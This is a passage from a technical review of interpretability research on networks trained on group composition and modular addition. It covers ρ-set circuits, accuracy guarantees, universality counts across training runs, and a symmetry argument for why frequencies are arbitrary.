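The inputs and the candidate now appear only in the combination a⁻¹cb⁻¹, which is the identity exactly when c = ab. Wu and colleagues call such logits *bi-equivariant* because replacing a with ga, b with bh and c with gch leaves them unchanged. If an exact ρ-set circuit multiplies one of the 14,400 input pairs of S5 correctly, it therefore multiplies all of them correctly, and the right answer has the same margin over the runner-up each time. Trained networks are approximately bi-equivariant, although their architecture does not require it.

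When c is the right answer, the factor in front of the ReLU is wᵀw′. It is largest when w = w′, and in those terms the ReLU is zero. The terms that would lower the right answer's logit most therefore drop out. For irreps in general this is only a heuristic argument, but for the standard irrep of S5 there is a proof. Write h for a⁻¹cb⁻¹ and p(l) for the number that p assigns to object l. The sum then simplifies to

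```
logit(c) = constant − sum over objects l of  ReLU( p(h(l)) − p(l) )
```

If h is the identity, nothing is deducted. Deductions are never negative, so no other candidate can score higher than the right answer. If the five numbers in p are all different, every other h moves some object to a place with a larger number, so the right answer scores strictly higher than every other candidate. Wu and colleagues prove that the right answer reaches the maximum score for every choice of p. Their proof covers any irrep that, together with copies of the trivial irrep, makes up a set of permutation matrices.

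With p = (−4, −2, 0, 2, 4), some of the deductions are as follows.

| h = a⁻¹cb⁻¹ | Deduction |
|---|---|
| Identity (right answer) | 0 |
| Swap 1 and 2 | 2 |
| Swap 1 and 5 | 8 |
| Move 1 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 to 4, 4 to 5 and 5 to 1 | 8 |
| Swap 1 and 5, and swap 2 and 4 | 12 |

The right answer's lead equals the smallest difference between two numbers in p, which is 2 here. This shows which choices of the five numbers work well, something the coset account did not show.

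The circuit also needs only 25 neurons, where the coset account suggests 50. Stander and colleagues' construction uses two neurons of opposite sign for each coset, which together compute an absolute value. When all 25 neurons share the same p, the differences p(h(l)) − p(l) sum to zero over the five objects. The positive differences then carry as much information as the absolute values, so the second neuron in each pair is unnecessary.

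These logits differ from characters because the standard character gives every swap the same score, whereas the circuit deducts 2 for one swap and 8 for another. If p is evenly spaced, the standard character explains about 53% of the variance in the circuit's logits. Chughtai and colleagues measured 39% to 60% in three of their S5 networks. They attributed the rest to approximation error, but an exact ρ-set circuit would leave a similar share unexplained.

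### Two neurons for the sign

The sign irrep has a cheaper circuit. With s for the sign of a permutation, it needs only two neurons and the bias that these networks add to their logits:

```
s(c) − s(c)·ReLU( s(a) − s(b) ) − s(c)·ReLU( s(b) − s(a) )
     =  s(c) · ( 1 − |s(a) − s(b)| )
     =  s(a) s(b) s(c)
```

The bias supplies the first s(c). The absolute difference is 0 if the signs agree and 2 if they differ, so the bracket equals s(a)s(b). The result is 1 for candidates c with the same parity as ab and −1 for the rest. Chughtai and colleagues' formula for the same product of signs uses four ReLUs and no bias.

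### How the two earlier observations fit together

Wu and colleagues call a function on the group a *projected ρ-set* if it has the form pᵀρ(g)v, where v belongs to a ρ-set and is fixed by at least one element besides the identity. Such a function has both properties that earlier researchers had observed in neurons. It is irrep sparse, meaning confined to one irrep, because pᵀρ(g)v is a linear combination of the entries of ρ(g). It is also constant on the left cosets of H, the subgroup of elements that fix v, because all members of a coset gH send v to the same vector. If some ρ(g) sends v to another vector in the set, the subgroup that fixes that vector is a conjugate of H. This is why the two inputs of a neuron use conjugate subgroups.

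Wu and colleagues also argue the converse, that a function with both properties must be a projected ρ-set. Suppose f is constant on the left cosets of H. Multiplying by a group element permutes these cosets, which gives a permutation matrix for every element. f(g) is then the dot product of a fixed vector with a basis vector moved by g. Splitting the permutation matrices into irreps splits f into one term per irrep. If f is confined to a single irrep, only one term remains, and it has the required form.

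The last step assumes that the irrep occurs only once in the permutation matrices. In S5 this holds for every subgroup with eight or more elements but fails for some smaller ones. For example, let f(g) be the number of objects among 3 and 4 that the permutation g leaves in place, minus 2/5. This function is confined to the standard irrep and is constant on the left cosets of the two-element subgroup generated by the swap of 1 and 2. But it is a sum of two projected ρ-sets and cannot equal a single one, because its coefficient matrix has rank two. The equivalence holds if the matrix is also required to have rank one, a property Wu and colleagues observed in their S5 networks.

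For a single neuron, the ρ-set account adds little to the two earlier observations combined. Its new claims are about how a neuron's output weights follow from its input weights, and how the neurons of one circuit share p and cover every pair of vectors.

### From the account to a guarantee

To test these claims, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that takes a trained network and a set of labels. The labels give each neuron's irrep, its vectors and its circuit. The program then takes four steps:

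1. It builds an idealised network from the labels, with the exact formulas in place of the trained weights. Beforehand it checks that the labelled vectors really form ρ-sets, that each circuit uses a single p and that all pairs have equal total weight.
2. It computes the right answer's lead in the idealised network for one input pair. Because the logits are equivariant on both sides, the lead is the same for every other pair.
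3. For each input pair, it bounds how far the trained network's logits can be from the idealised ones, assuming that the differences in the weights combine in the most harmful way.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than this bound. The trained network must answer all of them correctly, so their share is a lower bound on its accuracy.

Wrong labels cannot inflate the accuracy guarantee, because they only make the idealised network match the trained one less closely. A separate automated procedure finds the labels, and the reported running time doesn't include this step. The procedure's clustering is fragile, so Wu and colleagues ran it several times per network and kept the labels that gave the best guarantee. Each network also needs its own labels. Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that researchers still have to train a network before they can find out which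 irreps it uses.

For a group of n elements and a network of m neurons, brute force computes n logits for each of n² input pairs, which takes time proportional to mn³. The program avoids computing every logit for every pair, so it takes time proportional to mn². On S5, where n = 120 and m = 128, constant factors reduced the speedup to about threefold.

| Method, on 100 networks | Mean guaranteed accuracy | Mean time |
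|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 s |
| ρ-set account | 50.4% | 0.75 s |
| Coset account | 0% | not reported |

The mean is 50.4% because the guarantee was close to 100% for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the others. On inspection, 55% of the networks fitted the ρ-set account, and their mean guarantee was 91.7%. The remaining 45% contributed almost nothing to the overall mean.

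A guarantee near 100% is strong evidence because it covers every input and allows for the worst combination of errors. It shows that the trained weights are so close to an exact ρ-set circuit that the remaining differences cannot change the answers. Those differences also seem to be mostly noise, since replacing all the weights with their idealised versions lowered the loss in every network that fitted the explanation.

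The guarantee covers only which answer the network ranks first, not how confident it is in that answer. Wu and colleagues tried two ways to derive a bound on the loss from their work, but neither gave a meaningful result.

### Networks that do not fit

Wu and colleagues identified two ways in which networks deviate from the account. In some networks, p varies between neurons of the same circuit. The change of variables then no longer removes a and b from the ReLU, and the lead may differ between input pairs. These networks had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training found a poorer solution. Their versions of p were still not arbitrary, because they all lay in a two-dimensional plane.

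In other networks, some pairs of vectors have no neuron, so the double sum is incomplete. Wu and colleagues speculate, without having tested it, that these networks approximate the sum with a sample of its terms, much as the ReLU neurons in modular addition approximate an integral.

Even in the 45% of networks that deviate, individual neurons were irrep sparse and constant on cosets, so finding these properties is not enough to establish whether researchers understand how a network combines its neurons. The failed proofs showed that this understanding was missing for the deviating networks, which Wu and colleagues count as a success of the method.

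Deviations were at least as common in the other two groups with reported proofs: the account failed to describe 48% of the networks trained on S4 and 78% of those trained on A5. Missing pairs were a more frequent problem in these groups than in S5, and they were generally more common when the ρ-sets were large compared with the group. An icosahedron has twelve corners, so a complete circuit for it needs 144 neurons, compared with 25 for the standard irrep of S5. However, giving the A5 networks 256 neurons and weaker weight decay did not noticeably reduce the number of missing pairs.

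The coset account's 0% should be read more cautiously. To build a proof from the account, Wu and colleagues averaged the weights over cosets and assumed the worst about everything it leaves open. The idealised networks scored the right answer highest, but its lead was smaller than the bound on the error. Training networks without the output bias, which the account does not mention, did not help. Wu and colleagues stress that this does not refute the account, because turning an informal explanation into a proof involves choices, and some of theirs may have been too pessimistic. A failed proof is only weak evidence against an explanation, although a tight guarantee is strong evidence for one; the reverse holds for interventions.

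### Complex irreps and larger networks

All irreps of S5 can be written with real matrices, but many groups have irreps that need complex numbers. Wu and colleagues looked at such groups only briefly. They rewrote each complex irrep as a real one of twice the dimension and found that the neurons' coefficient matrices had rank two instead of one. They conjecture that the network runs the same circuit with complex vectors and takes the real part, which would explain the higher rank.

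He and colleagues have since supported this theoretically. Their theorem on squaring neurons also yields coefficient matrices of rank one over the complex numbers, with the output matrix proportional to the product of the two input matrices. Wu and colleagues had observed the same relations in ReLU networks. Experiments on a non-commutative group of 21 elements, which has a conjugate pair of three-dimensional complex irreps, agreed with the prediction. The theorem does not establish that the vectors form complete ρ-sets, because how the neurons of a circuit combine remains unproved for non-commutative groups.

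He and colleagues state the result for every finite group, but it needs an exception for *quaternionic* irreps, which have real characters but can't be written with real matrices in any coordinates. The smallest example is a two-dimensional irrep of a group with eight elements. A network's weights are real, and every nonzero real function has a coefficient matrix of rank two for this irrep, so rank one is impossible. After rewriting quaternionic irreps as real ones, Wu and colleagues found rank four, which corresponds to rank two over the complex numbers.

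Extending compact proofs to larger networks has been harder, partly because researchers have had to write a new proof for every model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to automate the proof writing with a *crosscoder*, a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's internal values at many layers from one shared list of features. The procedure treats each feature separately and bounds the error from features that interact. In tests on a 33-million-parameter language model trained to write simple stories, the bounds were informative for individual layers of neurons, but the errors for the whole model were too large to guarantee anything.

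## Counts across random seeds, groups and architectures

An accuracy proof covers a single trained network. To test whether an explanation holds for networks in general, researchers have to train many and count how often it holds. The counts so far support the claim that networks trained on group composition draw on one family of features, but contradict the claim that they all learn the same features from it. Whether the networks also share a mechanism or an algorithm depends heavily on how broadly one defines those terms.

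### A census of irreps

Chughtai and colleagues trained networks on seven groups: addition modulo 113 and modulo 118, the symmetries of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides, and the permutation groups S5, S6 and A5. For each group they trained four one-hidden-layer networks and four transformers, 56 networks in all. They called an irrep *key* to a network if the correlation between the irrep's character and the network's logits was above 0.005.

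In the census, a few key irreps accounted for nearly everything in the weights, which is what makes finding them there meaningful. Averaged over seeds, they explained at least 99% of the input embeddings in the one-hidden-layer networks and at least 94% in the transformers. They also explained at least 93% of the map to the logits in both architectures. On every group, removing the key irreps' ρ(ab) terms made the average loss worse than guessing.

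The opposite test keeps only those terms:

| Group | One hidden layer: loss | Only ρ(ab) terms | Transformer: loss | Only ρ(ab) terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition mod 113 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.0069 | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.021 |
| Addition mod 118 | 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0036 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.26 |
| 59-sided polygon | 6.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 61-sided polygon | 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.016 | 0.096 |
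| S5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.4 × 10⁻⁹ |
| S6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| A5 | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.049 | 0.00077 |

Chughtai and colleagues summarise this as having no effect on performance. That is fair for the three permutation groups, where the loss fell. For modular addition, the loss rose by a factor of several hundred or much more, although it stayed far below the loss of about 4.7 from uniform guessing. Each average covers only four seeds, so one poor run could account for much of the rise.

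They also trained 50 one-hidden-layer networks on S5 alone. The sign and standard irreps appeared most often. The standard irrep multiplied by the sign and the two five-dimensional irreps appeared less often, at roughly equal rates, and the six-dimensional irrep never appeared. Networks most often had two key irreps, usually sign and standard, but some had more. Across the census, transformers learned fewer irreps than one-hidden-layer networks, despite having more parameters.

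The order in which networks learned irreps also varied, although the sign irrep consistently came first. Lower-dimensional irreps usually appeared before higher-dimensional ones. One network generalised in two jumps because it learned different irreps at different times.

Chughtai and colleagues took these results as support for weak universality and evidence against strong universality. They treat irreps as the features, and the ways the weights manipulate them as the circuits. The list of possible features was the same for every network trained on a given group, and they compare it to a periodic table. But networks with the same architecture and training data learned different irreps from the list, so a researcher could not infer from one S5 network which irreps another had learned.

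The evidence for weak universality is stronger for features than for circuits. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that all their networks multiply irrep matrices, but coset detectors or a complete ρ-set circuit would also score well in their comparison across networks, as they would in the study of a single S5 network.

### Two irreps of the same dimension

Networks trained on S5 often learned five-dimensional irreps, and they learned the standard irrep more often than the standard irrep times the sign. Chughtai and colleagues had expected networks to learn only these two four-dimensional irreps, either one or both, with an arbitrary choice between them, because they are the smallest faithful irreps of S5. The uneven split between the two was even more puzzling because, they report, the one learned less often performs better for a given overall size of the weights.

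Wu and colleagues offer an explanation based on circuit size. The smallest ρ-set for the standard irrep consists of the five vectors v₁ to v₅. When this irrep is multiplied by the sign, an odd permutation that sent v₁ to v₂ sends it to −v₂ instead. A ρ-set that contains the five vectors must therefore also contain their negatives, which makes ten. A complete circuit has one neuron for every ordered pair, so it needs 100 neurons instead of 25.

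| Irrep of S5 | Dimension | Smallest ρ-set | Neurons in a complete circuit | Frequency in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | 2 | 2 (special circuit) | high |
| Standard | 4 | 5 | 25 | high |
| First five-dimensional | 5 | 6 | 36 | lower |
| Standard times sign | 4 | 10 | 100 | lower |
| Second five-dimensional | 5 | 10 | 100 | lower |
| Six-dimensional | 6 | 20 | 400 | never |

Wu and colleagues report that the ordering by ρ-set size matches the ordering by learning frequency, while the ordering by dimension does not. (One of their lists gives 12 vectors for the second five-dimensional irrep. But the subgroup they name as fixing a vector has 12 elements, hence 120/12 = 10 cosets, and another of their lists has 10.)

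The last row fits particularly well. The networks had 128 hidden neurons, too few for a complete circuit, which needs 400. This is not conclusive, because some networks work with incomplete circuits. Training much wider networks would test the explanation, since they should sometimes learn the six-dimensional irrep.

ρ-set size explains the middle of the table less well. A circuit for the first five-dimensional irrep needs about a third as many neurons as a circuit for either of the next two irreps, yet networks learned all three about equally often. Dimension alone would also predict that networks learn the sign irrep often and the six-dimensional irrep rarely. The evidence for ρ-set size over dimension therefore comes mostly from comparing the two four-dimensional irreps, and Wu and colleagues already knew the result of that comparison when they proposed the explanation.

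Jeong and colleagues later observed the same preference in all twenty of their unrestricted S5 runs. ρ-set size predicts which irrep networks prefer, but not that they should always choose it, since 100 neurons also fit into a layer of 128. Twenty runs are too few to establish that they always do, because if networks chose the less popular irrep 10% of the time, it would still be absent from all twenty runs about one time in eight.

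Circuit size also cannot alone determine which irrep a network learns, since slightly tilting the initial embeddings was enough to make networks learn the less commonly learned irrep. The number of neurons seems to bias the outcome, but the starting weights can override this bias. It is unclear why gradient descent should have this bias, because weight decay penalises large weights, not the number of neurons. Theoretical results conflict on whether training favours irreps of low or high dimension.

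Levine's open problems for mathematicians include predicting which irreps a network will learn. The problem assumes a fixed finite group and a one-hidden-layer network of a given width, with random Gaussian starting weights and idealised continuous training with weight decay. The irreps visible in the trained network's outputs are a random subset of the group's irreps, and the problem is to determine the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the weight decay. Levine says a theorem would have to explain the irreps that Chughtai and colleagues recorded.

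### One abstract algorithm for modular addition

Networks with different features could still follow the same strategy. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) claim in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all networks trained on modular addition do, whatever their architecture or depth. They call this strategy an approximate Chinese remainder theorem.

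The original theorem reconstructs a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 after division by 7 and remainder 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. The first remainder narrows the answer to the coset {3, 10, 17, ...} and the second to the coset {10, 23, 36, ...}, and only 10 is in both. This works because 91 is 7 × 13. A prime modulus such as 113 has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues loosen the idea of a coset.

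Their example compares frequency 11 modulo 66 and modulo 67. Modulo 66, the wave cos(2π·11x/66) repeats every six steps, so it has exactly the same value at 0, 6, 12 and so on. These numbers form a coset. Modulo 67, the value is 1 at 0, about 0.996 at 6 and about 0.982 at 12, and it keeps falling slowly. Numbers like these, reached from a centre by repeating a fixed step, form an *approximate coset*. In the proposed algorithm, a network uses a few frequencies and has neurons for different approximate cosets at each one. Adding up the neurons' outputs identifies the one candidate answer that fits at every frequency.

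McCracken and colleagues also estimate how many frequencies this takes. If a network picks m frequencies at random and weights them equally, the right answer leads every other candidate by more than δm, with probability at least q, when

```
m  >  ( 2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2q) ) / ( ln(π/δ) − 1 )
```

With q = 1/2 and δ = 0.156, this reduces to m > ln n, or m > 4.7 for n = 113. The five networks that Nanda and colleagues analysed had between three and five frequencies. The derivation replaces each cosine with a parabola, which is accurate only near the peak, so the formula is better read as a heuristic than an exact bound. It gives a number of frequencies sufficient for a good lead, but doesn't explain why training should stop at that number.

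The experiments behind the claim are broad:

- McCracken and colleagues trained networks without attention on moduli from 3 to 4,999 and transformers on moduli from 7 to 4,013, both prime and composite. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus.
- For networks with one to four layers, they trained ten seeds at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced every neuron with a fitted sum of waves. Over much of this range, all ten networks still answered every pair correctly. Single waves in a and in b were enough for networks without attention, while the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a + b.
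- In 5,000 networks trained on addition modulo 66, the frequencies that correspond to exact cosets appeared more often than others.

McCracken and colleagues also explained an apparent exception, the embeddings that formed lines or curves instead of circles in the study by Zhong and colleagues. They repeated the analysis and found that such curves arise when a plot's two axes belong to different frequencies. When both axes belonged to the same frequency, the plots showed circles.

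Networks with one-hot inputs and a single hidden layer learned nearly all of the roughly n/2 possible frequencies, as in Gromov's construction. Adding either a trainable embedding or a second hidden layer reduced the number to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues write that they do not know why.

The claim's main weakness is that an approximate coset can be very large. The wave of frequency 11 modulo 67 is positive at 33 of the 67 numbers, and those 33 count as one approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues prove that first-layer neurons activate only on approximate cosets, but they acknowledge that every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem. The theorem therefore adds little to the finding that the neurons are sinusoidal.

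The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. The theorem would use one frequency for each factor of a composite modulus, but the networks often learned only one frequency with exact cosets, alongside others without them. McCracken and colleagues originally expected networks to learn the exact theorem, and broadened the hypothesis when they found no meaningful difference between the two kinds of neuron. The Clock, the Pizza and Gromov's network still fit a useful common description, in which a network uses a few frequencies and many phases to compute a sum that peaks at the right answer.

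They conjecture that networks trained on any group will use cosets or approximate cosets. Their own experiments cover only modular addition, and for permutation groups they rely on the results of Stander and colleagues. Most other kinds of group remain untested, apart from the dihedral groups that McCracken, Wei and colleagues studied.

McCracken and colleagues present their results as evidence against the matrix-multiplication account. With small training batches, about 5% of the embedding weights they examined lay outside the range from −1 to 1, which is impossible for entries of a rotation matrix. This is weak evidence, because a network can enlarge one layer's weights and shrink the next layer's to compensate. They also found that neurons with the same frequency had different phases. They propose instead that the embeddings hold scaled projections of the matrices, where each projection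 is the dot product of one fixed vector with the result of applying ρ(a) to another. Wu and colleagues found the same form, pᵀρ(g)v, in permutation groups.

### The geometry of Clock and Pizza networks

*On the geometry and topology of representations* reports that networks with ordinary and with constant attention arrange the input pairs in the same shape, and that the Clock does not arise in practice. It disputes the earlier view that the Clock and the Pizza are a counterexample to universality. Researchers had held that view because changing the attention seemed to produce a different circuit for the same task.

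The argument starts from neurons whose pre-activation is one wave in a plus one wave in b. With A and B for the angles of a and b at the neuron's frequency, and φ and φ′ for the neuron's phases, each pre-activation expands to

```
cos(A + φ) + cos(B + φ′)  =  cos φ · cos A  − sin φ · sin A
                           + cos φ′ · cos B − sin φ′ · sin B
```

In general, all neurons of that frequency are therefore linear combinations of four numbers, cos A, sin A, cos B and sin B. These numbers place a on one circle and b on another, so the pairs (a, b) form a *torus*, the surface of a ring. If φ = φ′ in every neuron, the neurons depend only on the two sums cos A + cos B and sin A + sin B. These sums are twice the coordinates of the Pizza's midpoint, and the pairs fill a disc. The Clock would require cos(A + B) and sin(A + B), which are not linear combinations of the four numbers.

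To see which shape occurs, the researchers trained one-hidden-layer networks on addition modulo 59 in four versions: ordinary attention, constant attention, and two without attention that either add or concatenate the embeddings. The main text gives a total of 703 networks, but an appendix gives 703 for each version. In the example networks with attention or added embeddings, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variance in the pre-activations of one frequency, as expected for a disc. Zhong and colleagues had published one of these networks as a Clock. With concatenated embeddings, four dimensions explained about 25% each, as expected for a torus.

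The researchers also recorded which input pair activated each neuron most. Equal phases should put this pair near the diagonal a = b, and in the first three versions it was usually there. They compared the versions with *maximum mean discrepancy*, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions:

| Comparison | Distance |
|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.024 |
| Added embeddings and constant attention | 0.097 |
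| Added embeddings and ordinary attention | 0.124 |

The versions are very similar, but all the differences between them were statistically significant. In deeper networks, counting the holes in each shape gave consistent results across 100 seeds per model. The first layer mostly contained a disc, or a torus in models that used concatenation, and later layers contained a circle or a disc. Some logits also came out as discs, and the researchers attribute the cases they checked by hand to the method's difficulty in detecting a small hole.

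Ruling out the Clock requires experiments, because the formula already assumes that neurons add a wave in a to a wave in b and never multiply them. A figure of 99% of the variance is not conclusive, since the answer in S5 networks depended on a component with only 11% of the variance. The replacement tests by McCracken and colleagues are better evidence, because transformers kept full accuracy when purely additive waves replaced their first-layer neurons.

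It is less clear how far the result extends. Nanda and colleagues found products of waves in attention heads when they used 512 neurons and trained on 30% of the pairs, whereas the newer networks had 1,024 neurons and trained on 90%. Zhong and colleagues had found that greater width favours the Pizza, so the newer conditions may have made the Clock less likely. The two kinds of network also give different results on Zhong and colleagues' tests. Networks with the same kind of first layer can produce different logits, as Yip and colleagues showed when they found Clock-like logits in a network with constant attention.

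Networks with concatenated embeddings do form a different shape, but *On the geometry and topology of representations* counts it as the same class because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. The torus is just the two inputs, each placed on its own circle, so claiming that every network uses a torus or a projection of it is nearly the same as claiming that the first layer adds waves and does not multiply them.

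### Fourier features without a neural network

The shared features might come from neural networks or from the task. Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, tested this with a kernel machine, which has no neurons and predicts by comparing a new input with the training examples. Their method, the *recursive feature machine*, repeatedly fits the kernel machine, then uses how its predictions change with the inputs, on average, to decide which input directions should count most in the next round of comparisons.

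On modular arithmetic, test accuracy rose from near zero to perfect within a few rounds, although the training loss was zero throughout. Over those rounds, the matrix of important directions became *block-circulant*, meaning that within each block, every row is the row above it shifted by one place. Multiplying a wave by such a matrix gives a wave of the same frequency, so sines and cosines are its natural coordinates. Mallinar and colleagues also found block-circulant structure in trained neural networks, and gave theoretical evidence that the kernel machine uses it to carry out the Fourier computation that Nanda and colleagues described.

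This is good evidence that Fourier features do not depend on neurons or gradient descent. It gives no information about which frequencies a network learns, because a circulant matrix can give weight to any number of them.

### Universality claims and their counts

The claims that hold for the most networks rule out the fewest possibilities. Nearly every network fits the claim that it uses irreps, or that it uses a few frequencies with many phases, but claims that specify which irreps it uses or describe its complete circuit fail for many networks.

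| Claim | Level | Counts for | Counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks draw on a few irreps of the group | Feature family | All 56 networks of Chughtai and colleagues, on seven groups; also a non-neural learner for modular addition | One-hot networks with one hidden layer use nearly all frequencies, not a few |
| Similarly trained networks learn the same irreps | Specific irreps | Standard irrep in 20 of 20 S5 runs by Jeong and colleagues | Choice and number varied over 50 S5 runs; five seeds modulo 113 gave five different sets of frequencies |
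| Networks multiply irrep matrices | Mechanism | The 56 networks contain the predicted functions, which other mechanisms also produce | Over 99% of neurons in 228 networks on S5 and S6 concentrate on cosets, which the claim does not predict |
| Networks sort products into cosets | Mechanism | The same 228 networks | No accuracy guarantee for any of 100 S5 networks; no usable exact cosets for a prime modulus |
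| Networks form complete ρ-set circuits | Mechanism | 55% of S5, 52% of S4 and 22% of A5 networks inspected by Wu and colleagues | The remaining 45%, 48% and 78% |
| Clock and Pizza networks share a first-layer geometry | Mechanism | Similar distributions in a study of 703 or more networks modulo 59 | Small but significant differences; concatenated embeddings give a torus instead of a disc |
| Networks follow an approximate Chinese remainder theorem | Abstract algorithm | Wave fits in networks of one to four layers; logarithmic growth in frequencies up to a modulus of 4,999 | About n/2 frequencies in one-hot networks with one hidden layer; McCracken and colleagues tested only cyclic groups |

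## The symmetry argument for arbitrary frequencies

Different training runs on addition modulo 113 produce networks with different frequencies, and no frequency has a special role in the addition table. A symmetry argument shows that, under common training conditions, every frequency is equally likely to appear in a trained network. For other groups, the same argument shows which irreps must be equally likely and which need not be. No published source appears to give the full derivation or to apply it to addition modulo 118 and the permutation groups. Those steps are deductions from the definitions, while the relevant counts come from published tables of trained networks.

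### Relabelling a trained network

For a prime p, multiplying every number by a fixed non-zero u is an automorphism of addition modulo p, because u(a + b) = ua + ub and the multiplication can be undone. It turns a wave of frequency k into a wave of frequency uk:

```
cos( 2πk(ux)/p )  =  cos( 2π(uk)x/p )
```

We can build a new network from one trained on addition modulo 113 by giving each number x the weights that belonged to 8x, at both the inputs and the outputs. On inputs a and b, the new network gives candidate c the logit that the old one gave 8c on inputs 8a and 8b, so it is correct on (a, b) exactly when the old network was correct on (8a, 8b). Accuracy and loss over the whole addition table stay the same, and so does the overall size of the weights, because the weights have only changed places.

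Multiplying the five key frequencies in the main network of Nanda and colleagues by 8 changes them as follows, with k and −k counted as one frequency:

| Old frequency | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times 8 | 112 | 280 | 328 | 336 | 416 |
| Remainder modulo 113 | 112 | 54 | 102 | 110 | 77 |
| New frequency | 1 | 54 | 11 | 3 | 36 |

The new set works as well as the old one, though it may look more natural because 1 and 3 are slow waves that vary smoothly along the number line. With equal weights on the old frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers were a + b ± 16, and the right answer scored 2.41 higher. With the new frequencies, the highest-scoring wrong answers are a + b ± 2, since 8 × 2 = 16, and the margin is again 2.41.

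For any two non-zero frequencies, some multiplier u turns one into the other, because division by a non-zero number is always possible modulo a prime. Since u and −u have the same effect on frequencies, these multipliers give 56 versions of a network trained modulo 113, including the original.

### Relabelling a training run

An equally good network could still be harder for training to reach. Ruling this out takes four conditions:

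- The inputs are one-hot, so they carry no information about which numbers are close together.
- The initial weights have the same distribution for every number. Independent draws from one distribution are enough.
- The training pairs are a random sample of the table, so a relabelled sample is as likely as the original.
- The optimiser applies the same update rule to every number's weights.

A second run can start with the same initial weights and training pairs as an ordinary run, but with both relabelled using u = 8. At the start, the two networks have the same training loss, and their gradients contain the same values in relabelled places. The optimiser then changes corresponding weights by the same amounts, so after one step the second network is still a relabelled copy of the first. The same reasoning applies to each later step. If the ordinary run ends with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42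 and 52, the second must end with 1, 54, 11, 3 and 36, apart from rounding errors.

The conditions on the weights and the sample make the two starting points equally likely, so the two outcomes are equally likely too. For any set K of frequencies and any non-zero u,

```
P( training ends with K )  =  P( training ends with uK )
```

A similar relabelling explains why phases are arbitrary. Replacing a with a + s, b with b + t and c with c + s + t also preserves the task. This relabelling shifts the phases of a network's waves without changing their frequencies.

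Common experimental set-ups come close to meeting the four conditions. Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues used one-hot inputs and the AdamW optimiser. AdamW uses the same formula to scale every weight's update from that weight's own past gradients, so relabelling does not affect how it works. Stander and colleagues drew a new training set uniformly at random for each run.

The closest published statement is in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025), which calls a learning algorithm *label-permutation equivariant* if renaming the answers in the training data renames its predictions in the same way. The paper notes that gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent with momentum have this property when the initial weights are independent and identically distributed. However, the argument about frequencies requires renaming the inputs as well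 as the answers, which this property does not cover.

### What the argument does not determine

All 56 frequencies modulo 113 have the same probability of appearing in a trained network. Sets of frequencies can differ in probability, because the argument only shows that sets are equally likely if they are in the same *orbit*, meaning that relabelling turns one into the other. The 3,819,816 sets of five frequencies form 68,211 orbits of 56 sets each. With equal weights, the set {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} gives the right answer a lead of only 0.085, compared with 2.41 for the set that Nanda and colleagues found. Training may well reach sets in the orbit of {1, 2, 3, 4, 5} less often.

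Any solution to Levine's open problem about which irreps a network learns must assign equal probability to sets of irreps in the same orbit, but symmetry alone does not determine that probability for any orbit.

Symmetry also does not fix the number of frequencies. Chughtai and colleagues counted three or four key frequencies in transformers trained modulo 113, and between 10 and 15 in one-hidden-layer networks. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* describes a network trained modulo 23 whose 512 ReLU neurons together cover all 11 frequencies. Relabelling leaves that complete set unchanged, so there is no arbitrary choice of set to explain.

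A neuron may not settle on one frequency at all. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) studies a single ReLU neuron trained on the full addition table modulo a prime p of at least 5. In the simplest example, the neuron initially responds only to the pair 0 + 0, and its output lowers the correct answer's logit. Training therefore weakens the response until it reaches zero. The gradient through the ReLU is then also zero, so the weights stop changing.

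The final weights are the same for every number except 0. Each frequency has an equal share of the weights, 2/(p − 1), or 1/56 for p = 113. Multiplication by u keeps 0 in place, so this outcome respects the symmetry without selecting any frequency. Memana proves that, under Gaussian initialisation, there is a positive probability of starting close enough to this example that training also fails to produce a single frequency.

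Within one run, the random starting weights and the training sample determine the result. The irreps in the census varied even when the training data were identical, so the starting weights alone can change the result. Explaining which property of those weights matters requires a theory of training.

Two changes to the set-up would break the symmetry. If every run uses the same training sample, that sample may favour some frequencies, since the symmetry guarantees equal probabilities only on average over samples. Training on the full table avoids this, because relabelling the full table gives the full table again. Inputs that reflect the order or the digits of numbers also break the symmetry, because multiplication by 8 scrambles both. Language models usually receive numbers in base ten, so the argument gives no reason to expect arbitrary periods in these models.

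Published runs allow only a rough check of whether all frequencies are equally likely. Frequencies 1 to 28 are half of the 56 frequencies, so they should make up about half of the key frequencies.

| Networks trained modulo 113 | Key frequencies from 1 to 28 | From 29 to 56 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight by Chughtai and colleagues | 31 | 32 |
| Five by Nanda and colleagues | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 36 | 47 |

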